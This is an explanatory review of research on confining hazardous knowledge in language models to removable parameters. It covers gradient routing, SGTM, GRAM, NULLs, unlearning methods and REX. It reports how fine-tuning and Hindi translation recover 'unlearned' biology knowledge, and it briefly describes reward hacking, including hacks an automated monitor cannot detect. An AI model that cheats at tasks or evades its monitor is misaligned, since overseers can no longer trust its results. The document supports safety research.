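Gradient routing handles missing labels better, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to an effect they call absorption. Routing the labelled virology texts creates neurons that help predict virology. When the model later trains on an unlabelled virology text, those neurons reduce the prediction error. A smaller error produces smaller gradients, so the rest of the model learns less from the text than it otherwise would.

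In one experiment, researchers confined what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single number in the vectors that pass between layers. After training, that number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had routed none of these words. In the virology experiment, too, the lasting rise in loss was almost as large when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement.

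The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* reports a test of how both methods handle missing labels, using a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The unwanted stories, about a fifth of the total, mentioned trees, forests or woodland. Whenever some of these stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict them than filtering did. With half of them labelled, gradient routing raised the loss on them by roughly 0.5 nats, compared with 0.3 for filtering. But the more text the researchers routed, the worse the model became at predicting the other stories. A commenter on the post argued that this decline would lead developers of the most advanced models to prefer filtering.

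Absorption also requires the reserved neurons and the rest of the model to run together. In DEMix, only one expert per layer processes each text, so the expert for ordinary stories handled the unlabelled tree stories alone and learned to predict them. When labels were missing, the model predicted tree stories better after the researchers removed the tree expert.

### SGTM and missing labels

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves one attention head and a few dozen feed-forward neurons in each layer for the unwanted subject, which was biology in their main experiment.

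| Label on the text | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All parameters active | Biology parameters only |
| Not biology | Biology parameters off | General parameters only |
| None | All parameters active | All parameters |

The second rule trains the model to work without its biology parameters, so deleting them later does less damage.

Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients at the outputs of a few layers. This altered the gradients that reached earlier layers, and the layers without a block could still learn from labelled texts. SGTM calculates every gradient and then, on biology texts, discards those for the general parameters in every layer. The change made training far more efficient. In a test on Wikipedia, a model trained with the older method finished with about the same losses that a model trained on filtered data had reached 20% of the way through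 its training.

To measure the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the ability to remove, and left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. At every rate of missing labels above zero, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did. With 1% of the labels missing, it came close to a perfect filter. Its loss on English was slightly higher, equivalent to stopping the filtered model's training about 80% of the way through.

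They also estimated how much Spanish had leaked into the general parameters. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus known amounts of Spanish, then found the amount that gave the same loss on Spanish as the SGTM model. With 20% of the labels missing, the SGTM model had trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but its remaining Spanish ability matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000, or 0.7% as many. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest is very small for a language model.

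Some direct evidence suggests that absorption is the cause. When Shilov and colleagues treated all texts as unlabelled, Spanish stories mainly changed the Spanish parameters. But Spanish stories also produced updates to the general parameters that were nearly as large as those from English. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

Spanish is an easy case because most of its vocabulary differs from English. Biology overlaps much more with other subjects, so the team's test of a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia is more informative. An automatic classifier labeled about 4% of the text as biology. The team compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

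The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. The figure should be high for biology and low for everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The filters have negative figures for other subjects because the filtered models used the saved compute to train on more text about those subjects. SGTM removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and preserved much more of the neighbouring subjects. However, it lost considerably more of the neighbouring subjects than the weak filter did.

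When the researchers fine-tuned the models on biology, the SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million biology tokens to catch up with an ordinary model. A model treated with RMU, a post-hoc unlearning method, needed only 13 million.

For access control, however, approved users also need a model that is good at biology. Even with its biology parameters in place, the SGTM model only matched the biology loss of an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute, so a vetted laboratory would have received a poor biology model. The researchers then reserved more neurons and let biology texts update some of the shared parameters. These changes cut the compute shortfall to 30% with the biology parameters in place. Removing those parameters raised it to 88%, not far below the 95% for filtering.

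### One core and a module for each domain

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) to produce a model that works well both with and without each capability. Each layer has a large core feed-forward block, which is always active, and one small block for each dual-use domain. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever blocks are on:

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in), summed over the core and all the modules,

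where Eᵢ is a block and mᵢ is 1 if that block is on and 0 if it is off. The core's m is always 1. Roland and colleagues originally called this a gradient-routed mixture of experts, but GRAM has no learned router. During training, the label on the text decides which modules run, and afterwards the provider decides.

The training rules differ for general and dual-use text. Here "core parameters" means everything outside the modules, including attention and the embeddings.

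| Batch of text | Active in the forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, sometimes with one random module | Everything active |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core parameters sometimes |

The random module in the first row prevents a problem that Roland and colleagues found in small models. If the modules never ran on general text during training, switching one on later disrupted how the model handled that text. If a module always ran on general text, the core came to depend on it and did badly with all the modules off. Running a module on 20–50% of general batches worked well.

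### How the compute ratio works

To calculate a compute ratio, Roland and colleagues first train an ordinary model on all the data and record its loss on, say, virology about 100 times during training. They then fit a curve to these points:

L(s) = A (s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants that they fit separately for each domain. Solving the curve for s gives the number of steps at which the ordinary model would reach any given loss ℓ:

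s = (A / ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀.

The compute ratio is the number of steps for the tested model's loss divided by the number for the ordinary model's final loss.

For example, suppose A is 6, α is 0.1, s₀ is 0, and the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 6 × 10,000^(−0.1), or about 2.39. If a GRAM model has a loss of 2.50 with its virology module off, the ordinary model would have reached that loss after (6 / 2.50)¹⁰, or about 6,340 steps. The compute ratio is therefore 0.63.

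In this example, removing the module undoes more than a third of the training but raises the loss by only 0.11 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about a tenth. A ratio well below 1 can therefore correspond to a modest change in predictions, and it doesn't translate directly into a score on virology questions. The ratio also isn't comparable with the SGTM percentages above, because Shilov and colleagues fitted their curves to the final losses of models of different sizes.

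### How much should the core learn from dual-use text?

Anthropic wrote in its public summary that GRAM temporarily freezes the general-purpose weights when the model trains on dual-use text, but Roland and colleagues explain in their technical post that they freeze these weights only some of the time. In their 800-million-parameter models, a randomly chosen half of the dual-use batches updated the general-purpose weights as well as the module.

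A virology paper also contains ordinary scientific English and general biology. If the core never learns from such papers, the model loses some general ability, and the module has to learn more by itself. But every update to the core from these papers can also store virology there, where no provider can switch it off. Experiments on the story models show both effects, reported as compute ratios.

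| Share of batches on the separated topics that update the core | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Leaving the core unchanged separates the topics well but makes the model worse at everything. If every batch updates the core, a short fine-tune brings a topic almost back to normal after its module is switched off. Roland and colleagues recommend updating the core on 30–50% of these batches.

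GRAM therefore lacks FlexOlmo's guarantee of complete removal. Some of what the model learned from labelled virology texts stays in the core, and how much has to be measured by experiment.

### Results on stories and on dual-use text

In the story experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a 26-million-parameter model on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. They compared GRAM with filtering and DEMix, and also with LoRA, which trains small add-on weights called adapters, and MaxEnt, which unlearns a topic after training by making the model's predictions on it as uncertain as possible. To test whether the removed topics could be recovered, they fine-tuned on 128 stories from each.

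| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering on every measure. DEMix did badly because it has no shared feed-forward block, so each small expert had to learn basic English from its own few stories.

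The effect is visible in the stories the models wrote. When a story opened with a boy hearing a strange whirring outside his home, the GRAM model continued it with a small glowing alien if its alien module was on. With the module off, it wrote a coherent story about tiny robots working in the fields.

The larger experiment used 800-million-parameter models and four more realistic domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialised code, such as a company's private software. The models trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million from each domain. The general text included other scientific papers in the same format, so that the results would reflect subject matter rather than format.

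With the virology module on, the model's compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. With the module off, the model predicted virology text about as badly as one that had never trained on it, while its performance on general text was almost unaffected. In sample sentences, predictions got worse mainly for specialist words such as "viral" and "latency", and hardly changed for ordinary vocabulary. Roland and colleagues could also turn a module partly on, and virology performance rose smoothly with the setting, so a provider could in principle give some users partial access.

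They then fine-tuned the models on a sample equal to about 1.3% of each removed domain's training text, making up to 200 passes over it and keeping the best result. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering, but fine-tuning undid most of MaxEnt's effect. This fits a finding by Shone and Dunlap (2026) in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods they tested for unlearning cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

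### Does LoRA do as well?

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a trained weight matrix and adds an adapter, the product of two much smaller matrices, which are the only part trained. Roland and colleagues trained a base model on general text alone, froze it, and trained one adapter for each domain. If the text was labeled correctly by domain, the base model was trained on no virology, so deleting the virology adapter removes everything learned from virology text.

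In the 800-million-parameter models, LoRA used the same amount of training compute as GRAM and roughly matched it on general text and on both the kept and removed domains. In a smaller comparison at 200 million parameters, with an improved version of the training procedure, GRAM was better at the domains it kept (1.11 against LoRA's 0.90), while LoRA removed the unwanted ones more thoroughly (0.61 against GRAM's 0.69).

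The researchers also built GRAM with adapters in place of its modules, and trained ordinary modules by the LoRA procedure. The results depended on the training procedure, specifically whether the dual-use text came throughout training or at the end, and hardly at all on the type of module. Adding the dual-use text at the end is probably simpler for a developer that already filters its training data.

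GRAM did clearly better than LoRA when the researchers switched on several modules together. GRAM's virology performance stayed the same with all four modules on, even though no more than one had run at a time during training. With all four LoRA adapters on, performance fell in every category. A provider with four domains can therefore offer all 16 combinations from one GRAM model, whereas with LoRA it might need to train an extra adapter for each combination.

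Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments suited LoRA, because adapters can hold only a limited amount of knowledge and each domain had just 40 million tokens. A real collection of virology or cybersecurity text could be much larger.

### Missing labels and larger models

LoRA and filtering both depend on accurate labels. To test this, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for 400-million-parameter models. LoRA and filtering treated the unlabelled text as general, so the shared parameters were trained on the dual-use material in it. GRAM processed the unlabelled text with the core and every module, and updated them all. With the dual-use modules off, GRAM's average compute ratio on the four domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering.

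This is strong evidence for absorption, but it has two gaps. The labels were missing at random, so every kind of virology text still had some labelled examples. In practice, a classifier might miss one kind completely, such as virology in informal language or in discussions of computer code. The researchers also tested only the core on its own. Some of the unlabelled virology could have ended up in the cybersecurity module, and a customer with access to cybersecurity alone would then get it.

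The team also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the amount of text in proportion. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. For all three methods, the compute ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can also learn from other texts, while larger models learn more that is specific to virology.

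As Roland and colleagues point out, a lower ratio means only that the larger models have fallen further behind ordinary models of their own size. The larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The fine-tuning attack also used the same 512 sequences at every size, so the attacker's data shrank relative to the training data as the models grew. That would make recovery look harder in larger models even if nothing else changed.

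The two largest sizes had only one training run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unusually well on the domain it kept. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches, made without adjusting another setting to match. They believe the true result would be close to that of filtering.

### Post-training and production use

All of these GRAM results measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can answer a question about virology or plan an experiment. The models are too small for such tests to be very informative. They are also too small to show whether a highly capable model could work out the missing knowledge itself.

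Roland and colleagues also did not put a GRAM model through post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. Post-training could weaken the separation. If the examples include answers about virology and training updates every parameter, as reinforcement learning does in BAR, the core could learn some of what the module was supposed to hold.

Gradient routing can work at this stage, at least for behaviour. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses it against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating at a task. When an automated monitor detects cheating, the method, GRAFT, confines the resulting update to a removable adapter. Removing the adapter after training can prevent even hacks that the monitor can't detect, as absorption would predict. The accompanying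 paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), covers models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning on examples. However, a tendency to cheat is very different from a body of scientific knowledge, and these experiments don't show whether GRAM's modules would stay separate through post-training.

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will. The method would complicate an already expensive training run, and developers would have to choose the domains before training began.

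### A removable part for every article

GRAM needs a new set of neurons for each domain, which would be impractical for millions of separate sources. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) introduces NULLs, a method that makes each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles removable. It is meant mainly for cases such as a publisher demanding that a developer remove an article from a model already trained on it.

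Each feed-forward block in the 1-billion-parameter model has 500 "backbone" neurons, which are always active, and 8,000 others called sinks. For each training article, the software uses the title as the starting value for a pseudo-random number generator that picks 100 sinks, so the same title always gives the same 100. While the model trains on that article, only those sinks and the backbone are active.

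Two articles share an average of 1.25 sinks per block (100 × 100 / 8,000). But each sink neuron serves about 75,000 articles, so only the combination of sinks is specific to an article. Reusing neurons in different combinations lets a fixed pool serve so many articles.

Training doesn't specify which facts the model stores in the sinks. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the division to interference. The backbone learns from every article, so when a fact appears in only one, updates from the others tend to overwrite it. An article's sinks are active for few other articles, so they retain the fact more easily. Once the sinks supply the fact, the error disappears and the backbone has no error left to learn from. Facts that many articles repeat collect in the backbone because each repetition reinforces them.

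To test this, the researchers turned sentences from articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and calculated a truth ratio for each one:

truth ratio = probability of the correct answer / average probability of plausible wrong answers.

They adjusted the probabilities for the length of each answer and counted a fact as known if the truth ratio was above 1. To withhold an article, they replaced its sinks with those of the most similar other article. The ratio then fell sharply for most facts that appeared only in the withheld article, but barely changed for facts that were also in other articles. Two post-hoc unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

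NULLs could still answer some questions about facts that only the withheld article stated. A model retrained without the article could answer them too, presumably by inferring the answers from related material. On average, NULLs closely matched the retrained model for all three kinds of fact. NULLs also scored about the same as an ordinary model on four general tests (an average of 56.0% against 55.5%).

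A second experiment, on the *Harry Potter* novels, is closer to withholding a subject. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on web text sorted into 5,000 groups by topic, and on all seven books, which formed their own group. Given the first book's opening words, the model continued with characters and places from the series when the *Harry Potter* sinks were on, and wrote about a city council when they were off. With the sinks off, its loss on the books matched that of a model trained only on the web text, and prompts optimised to extract passages from the books worked no better on it than on that model.

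They then fine-tuned on part of the books and measured the loss on held-out passages. A model with post-hoc unlearning recovered within 10 steps. The NULLs model relearned the books at about the same rate as the model that had never trained on them.

These results don't show that NULLs could withhold virology. Masking one virology article would leave everything that other articles repeat, and masking all of them wouldn't remove what the backbone had already learned. A developer could instead treat all virology texts as a single source before training, as with the novels. But much of what the novels contain is specific to them, while virology shares its methods and vocabulary with the rest of biology. The backbone might therefore learn much of virology from permitted texts, as a model trained on filtered data would.

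## Can hazardous knowledge be moved into removable experts after training?

GRAM and SGTM steer a capability into its own parameters while the model is first learning it, so a developer with a finished model would have to pretrain it again to use them. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that unlearning exists to avoid the cost of retraining a frontier model. But in a finished model, knowledge of virology already sits in many experts, including any always-active ones, and in the attention parameters, so adding an empty module wouldn't move that knowledge into it.

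### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

RMU, a widely used unlearning method, trains the model so that hazardous text produces internal vectors close to a fixed random direction at one chosen layer, while ordinary text produces nearly the same vectors as before. The later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the hazardous subject comes up, but this training doesn't force the model to lose the knowledge itself.

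Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested an RMU-treated version of Zephyr-7B, a dense model. RMU had lowered its score on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, from 66.3% to 14.6%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing because the model often gave no answer. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on general web text raised its score to 65.7%. Without fine-tuning, translating the questions into Hindi doubled its score to 29.3%.

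Later work found the same weakness and some partial remedies. *BLUR* (2025) reports that fine-tuning restores more of the unlearned knowledge when its text overlaps with the unlearned subject. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that including one unrelated fine-tuning dataset in the unlearning procedure makes the unlearning last longer. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one, and it relearned the subject substantially more slowly. Training this second model takes much of the compute that unlearning is supposed to save.

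### Unlearning inside the existing experts

*SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identified an additional problem with unlearning in MoE models. Unlearning trains the model to fail on hazardous text, and the easiest way to fail is often to send that text to different experts. The experts that hold the knowledge are then left intact but unused, while unlearning damages experts that had little to do with the subject. Freezing the routers doesn't prevent this, because changes in one layer alter the vectors that the next layer's router receives.

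SEUF finds the one expert in the model that the router weights most heavily on hazardous text. It applies unlearning only to that expert and its row of the router, and adds a penalty that keeps the router choosing that expert. With ordinary RMU, Qwen1.5-MoE's score on WMDP fell from 41.9% to 26.1%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 59.8% to 35.6%. With SEUF, the model scored 25.4% on WMDP and 53.5% on MMLU, although only 0.06% of its parameters changed.

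It seems unlikely that so few parameters held all the hazardous knowledge. Zhu and colleagues tested this by forcing unlearned models to use the experts that the original router would have chosen. This raised the WMDP score from 26% to 37% for ordinary unlearning, and from 25% to 33% for SEUF. Their own method, GRIP, restricts changes to the router so that texts the model should still handle keep their experts, which pushes the unlearning into the experts' weights. The same test raised its score only from 24% to 27%. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem. Ordinary text rarely activates the experts that hazardous text uses most, so it does little to protect those experts' other functions during unlearning. The paper's method gives more weight to the ordinary tokens that do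 activate them.

All of these methods overwrite experts that stay in the model. A provider could keep the original model for approved users, but would then have to maintain two models.

### How REX works

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move the hazardous knowledge instead. Their method, REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, adds experts to a trained MoE model, concentrates the hazardous knowledge in them, and then removes those experts.

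The first step is to decide which experts to copy. For each expert i, REX measures how often the router picks it for hazardous text and for general text, and takes the difference:

Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(general).

If the router picks one expert for 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general ones, and another for 12% of hazardous tokens and 3% of general ones, the differences are 2 and 9 percentage points. REX therefore ranks the second expert higher, even though the first processes more hazardous text. In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their rows of the router.

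It then weakens the eight originals by multiplying them by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. At full strength, the originals would compete with their copies for hazardous tokens. Setting the originals to zero would severely damage the model's general ability, because they also do other work.

The next step is a short period of further training on both hazardous and general text, using the gradient masking that SGTM introduced. Hazardous text can update only the copies and the router. For general text, the software masks the copies before the router chooses, and only the original experts and the router learn. The originals therefore stop learning from hazardous text, and their knowledge of it should fade. Attention, the embeddings and the always-active experts stay frozen.

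In four of the six main experiments, including the one on biology in Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues set the copies' learning rate to zero, so the copies learned nothing at this stage. The copies kept the knowledge they had inherited, while training redirected hazardous tokens towards them and eroded the originals.

Two extra losses teach the router to separate the two streams. The mass loss concerns how much of the routing weight the copies receive. It applies a penalty if their average share falls below 75% on hazardous text (65% for one model) or rises above 2% on general text. The rank loss concerns whether the router selects a copy at all, since even a copy with a tiny weight takes a place from another expert. For general text, it is

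L = max(0, δ − (s_K − h_max)), averaged over tokens,

where s_K is the lowest score among the K original experts that the router would select, h_max is the highest score of any copy, and δ is a safety margin of 0.1. If s_K is 1.00 and the best copy scores 0.95, the gap is 0.05 and the loss is 0.05. Once the best copy scores 0.90 or less, the loss is zero. This matters for approved users, whose version of the model runs without a mask and has to keep general text away from the copies by itself.

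After this training, the copies received 65–76% of the routing weight on biology text, up from 17–27%. On cybersecurity text, which had much less training data, they received only 35–47%. The copies sometimes exceeded the ceiling for general text, and in one model they still received 20% of the weight.

Finally, REX removes the copies and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining experts in three early layers. The developer keeps the copies and reattaches them to fine-tune the complete model once to follow instructions. The developer then gives approved users the complete model and gives the public the same model without the copies.

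### Results before fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open MoE models, separately for biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with nine unlearning methods. Two of the models are closely related, since InternLM's *Intern S2 Preview* describes Intern-S2 as a continuation of Qwen3.5's pretraining. Moving the biology knowledge took at most 273 million tokens of training, while pretraining EMO, a much smaller model, took a trillion.

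| Model and subject | WMDP, original | WMDP, copies attached | WMDP, copies excised | MMLU, original | MMLU, copies attached | MMLU, copies excised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 85.0 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 74.3 | 72.6 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5, cyber | 57.6 | 46.5 | 28.2 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 80.7 |
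| Intern-S2, cyber | 58.9 | 52.8 | 26.3 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Gemma 4, cyber | 50.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 71.9 |

On Qwen3.5, removing the copies cut the WMDP-Bio score from 80.8% to 32.4%, not far above guessing. Jin and colleagues emphasise that the removal lowered the MMLU score by less than 3 points. But the public version scored 5.2 points below the original model, because adding the copies had already lowered the score by 2.3. The worst side effect was on Gemma 4, where the cybersecurity version's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%.

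At this stage, REX was about as good as the best unlearning methods. In biology on Qwen3.5, for example, RMU reached 44.1% on WMDP with no loss on MMLU. In some settings, several of the nine methods damaged the models so badly that Jin and colleagues left them out of those comparisons.

In Intern-S2, before the RMU clean-up, removing the eight copies from each layer lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.4% to 64.3%. Removing eight randomly chosen original experts from each layer instead left it at 78.9%, averaged over five random choices. MMLU scores were almost identical in the two cases. This shows that the copies matter specifically for biology, but random experts are a weak comparison. Removing the eight experts per layer that biology text used most in the untouched model would have shown how much the relocation training added.

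### How much of this is the clean-up?

The drop to 32.4% combines two very different operations, and the researchers also tested each one separately. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Relocation and excision only | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU clean-up only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Both | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |

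Excision alone left most of the ability in place. The clean-up alone, which is ordinary unlearning, removed more of it on every model. Before any fine-tuning, relocation and excision improved on the clean-up by 4 to 15 points.

Adding the copies back to the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. Jin and colleagues argue that the copies must therefore store the knowledge, but part of the 48-point gain probably comes from the copies providing a way around the clean-up. Before the clean-up, the copies made a difference of only 19 points, so the rest of the model still held a lot of biology knowledge. The clean-up then scrambled hazardous text in three of the 40 layers. With the copies attached, most hazardous tokens in those layers go to experts that the clean-up never touched, so the layers above can probably use the knowledge they hold again.

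Another ablation on Intern-S2 compared versions of the relocation training. After excision, the model scored 64.3% with the full method, 68.4% with gradient masking alone, 70.2% without the routing losses, and 65.9% without the mask on general text. Gradient masking stops new knowledge from entering the original experts but does not remove the knowledge already there. The differences between versions are small, and each comes from a single training run.

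### Fine-tuning before release and after it

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, with the life-science examples removed. On Qwen3.5, the RMU model's WMDP-Bio score rebounded from 44.1% to 78.3%, while the REX model ended at 42.8%. REX had the lowest score in all six settings. REX did worst in biology on Intern-S2, where its score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%, although RMU's rose to 82.0%.

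The comparison favours REX, however, because REX removed the copies after fine-tuning, while the other methods did all their unlearning before it. A developer using RMU could also apply it after fine-tuning. The order matters even more for an openly released model, because anyone who downloads and fine-tunes it starts with the copies already removed. Jin and colleagues also tested fine-tuning after removal, and the scores are again for WMDP-Bio.

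| Order of steps | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up only, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Excision and clean-up, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Excision and clean-up, copies reattached for fine-tuning, then excised again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

The middle row is the best guide to what happens after release. On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the scores of 63.0% and 64.6% nearly match those from excision alone (62.9% and 64.3%), so fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU clean-up but not the excision. Excision therefore appears to last longer than unlearning, but it removed only about 20 of the original 83 points. In cybersecurity, the clean-up survived better, and the released models would have scored about 36% after fine-tuning, compared with 51–59% for the originals.

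The bottom row applies to a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and does all the fine-tuning itself. Reattaching the copies helps because the router sends them text related to the hazardous subject, so they learn much of what fine-tuning would otherwise restore to the rest of the model. Such a company could mask the copies instead of removing them, which changed scores by less than half a point in the two settings where Jin and colleagues compared these methods. Its approved users would also get a capable model, since the fine-tuned versions with the copies attached scored only 2 to 6 points lower on WMDP than an ordinary fine-tuned model.

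Jin and colleagues did not test deliberate relearning. They fine-tuned only on ordinary data, and for biology they had removed even the harmless life-science examples. Someone trying to recover the knowledge would train on biology papers, and the finding in *BLUR* that overlapping text restores more suggests that the score would rise above 63%. Jin and colleagues also did not compare their model with one trained on filtered data, the standard that GRAM and SGTM had to meet, so it's unclear how much of the remaining score reflects hazardous knowledge rather than general biology and good guessing.

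### What ordinary users lose

General ability dropped mostly in neighbouring subjects. In the biology experiments, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the drop, although they make up 15% of the questions in MMLU.

| Model | Biology and health, original | Biology and health, public version | Other subjects, original | Other subjects, public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9 | 66.9 | 81.7 | 79.0 |
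| Intern-S2 | 88.7 | 68.2 | 84.4 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5 | 59.8 | 73.1 | 70.3 |

Qwen3.5 would therefore answer about a third of these questions wrong for a public user, up from about an eighth. Fine-tuning recovered some of the loss, bringing the score to 72.8%. The cybersecurity versions similarly lost computer science knowledge, with Qwen3.5's score falling from 81.8% to 58.5%.

Most of this loss came from moving and excising the experts. With only the RMU clean-up, Intern-S2 kept 85.8% on biology and health, compared with 68.2% with the full method. Jin and colleagues see this as a sign that excision removes knowledge, while RMU only blocks the answers to test questions. They may be right, but the loss also means that the copies hold a good deal of ordinary biology and medicine. REX chooses experts by comparing biology texts with general web text, which can't distinguish dangerous virology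 from the rest of biology. Comparing hazardous texts with harmless biology might pick out a narrower set of experts, though ordinary MoE models may not have experts that specialised.

### Several subjects in one model

Each of the REX models had removable experts for only one subject. *Safin-1.5* (2026), from the same laboratory, applied the method to biology and cybersecurity together, using a single set of 16 copies per layer. Removing that set substantially lowered WMDP scores in both subjects, and the effect lasted through later training. The same training almost completely reversed the effect of RMU alone.

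If biology and cybersecurity knowledge share one set of removable experts, a provider can't give a virology laboratory the first without the second. Separate sets would let the provider grant access to either subject alone, but neither team tested two sets in one model. Keeping the sets separate might be difficult, because each subject's tokens would have to go to its own set rather than to the original experts or another set. Removing one set could also send its tokens to another set that the user can still reach.

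## How could a provider keep a user out of certain experts?

Once a provider has gathered a subject into certain experts, by whatever method, it still needs software that keeps unauthorised requests away from them. The software has to work no matter what the user types, and usually on a computer that is handling many other people's requests at the same time.

Tiwari and colleagues built such a system with one expert for each security domain, such as a code repository. Each user's access policy lists the domains that the user may read. With 50 domains there are 2⁵⁰ possible policies, more than a quadrillion, so building a separate model for each policy is infeasible.

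### Non-interference

Their security standard, non-interference, has an exact definition. Suppose that D and D′ are two versions of the training data that match in every domain on the user's access policy a, but may differ in any other domain. For every such pair and every request x, the system must satisfy

M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x),

where M_D(a, x) is the full set of probabilities that the system trained on D gives to the possible outputs.

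For example, suppose an employee is allowed to read repository A but not repository B. If the company replaced every file in B and retrained the system, the assistant would have to give each possible answer to this employee exactly the same probability as before. A password in B therefore can't leak to the employee, however they word the request. The definition also covers when an answer stops, since its length could reveal information.

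Differential privacy, a more common protection, adds random noise during training so that no single text affects the model much. It still lets a little information leak, and it limits what every user gains from the protected texts, even users with permission to read them.

### Choosing only among permitted experts

Tiwari and colleagues had to stop forbidden data from affecting the output through the experts' weights, the choice of experts, or the way the system combines their predictions.

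They protect the weights by starting from a model trained on public text, freezing it, and training a separate set of small adapters on each domain. They call each set an expert. Unlike an expert in an MoE layer, it has an adapter in every layer of the model, and the system selects it for a long stretch of text rather than for each token. In GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI, an expert had 14 million trainable parameters, compared with 117 million for a full copy of the model, and predicted text almost as well.

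The choice of experts is harder to protect. Suppose an ordinary router has trained on every repository, and the files in B taught it to send a certain product name to one permitted expert rather than another. An employee without access to B would then get a slightly different answer because of B, even though B's own expert never ran. The researchers therefore don't train a router. Their software uses BERT, an older public language model, to turn a sample of the user's text into a vector. It compares this vector with one that represents each permitted domain, and scores the domain as

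score(n) = φ(n) + λ S(n).

Here φ(n) is the similarity between the two vectors, and S(n) is domain n's share of the training samples the user may access. The constant λ, normally 0.4, determines how much the system favours experts with more training data. The system then uses the three experts with the highest scores. It calculates the shares over permitted domains only, so even the size of a forbidden domain has no effect.

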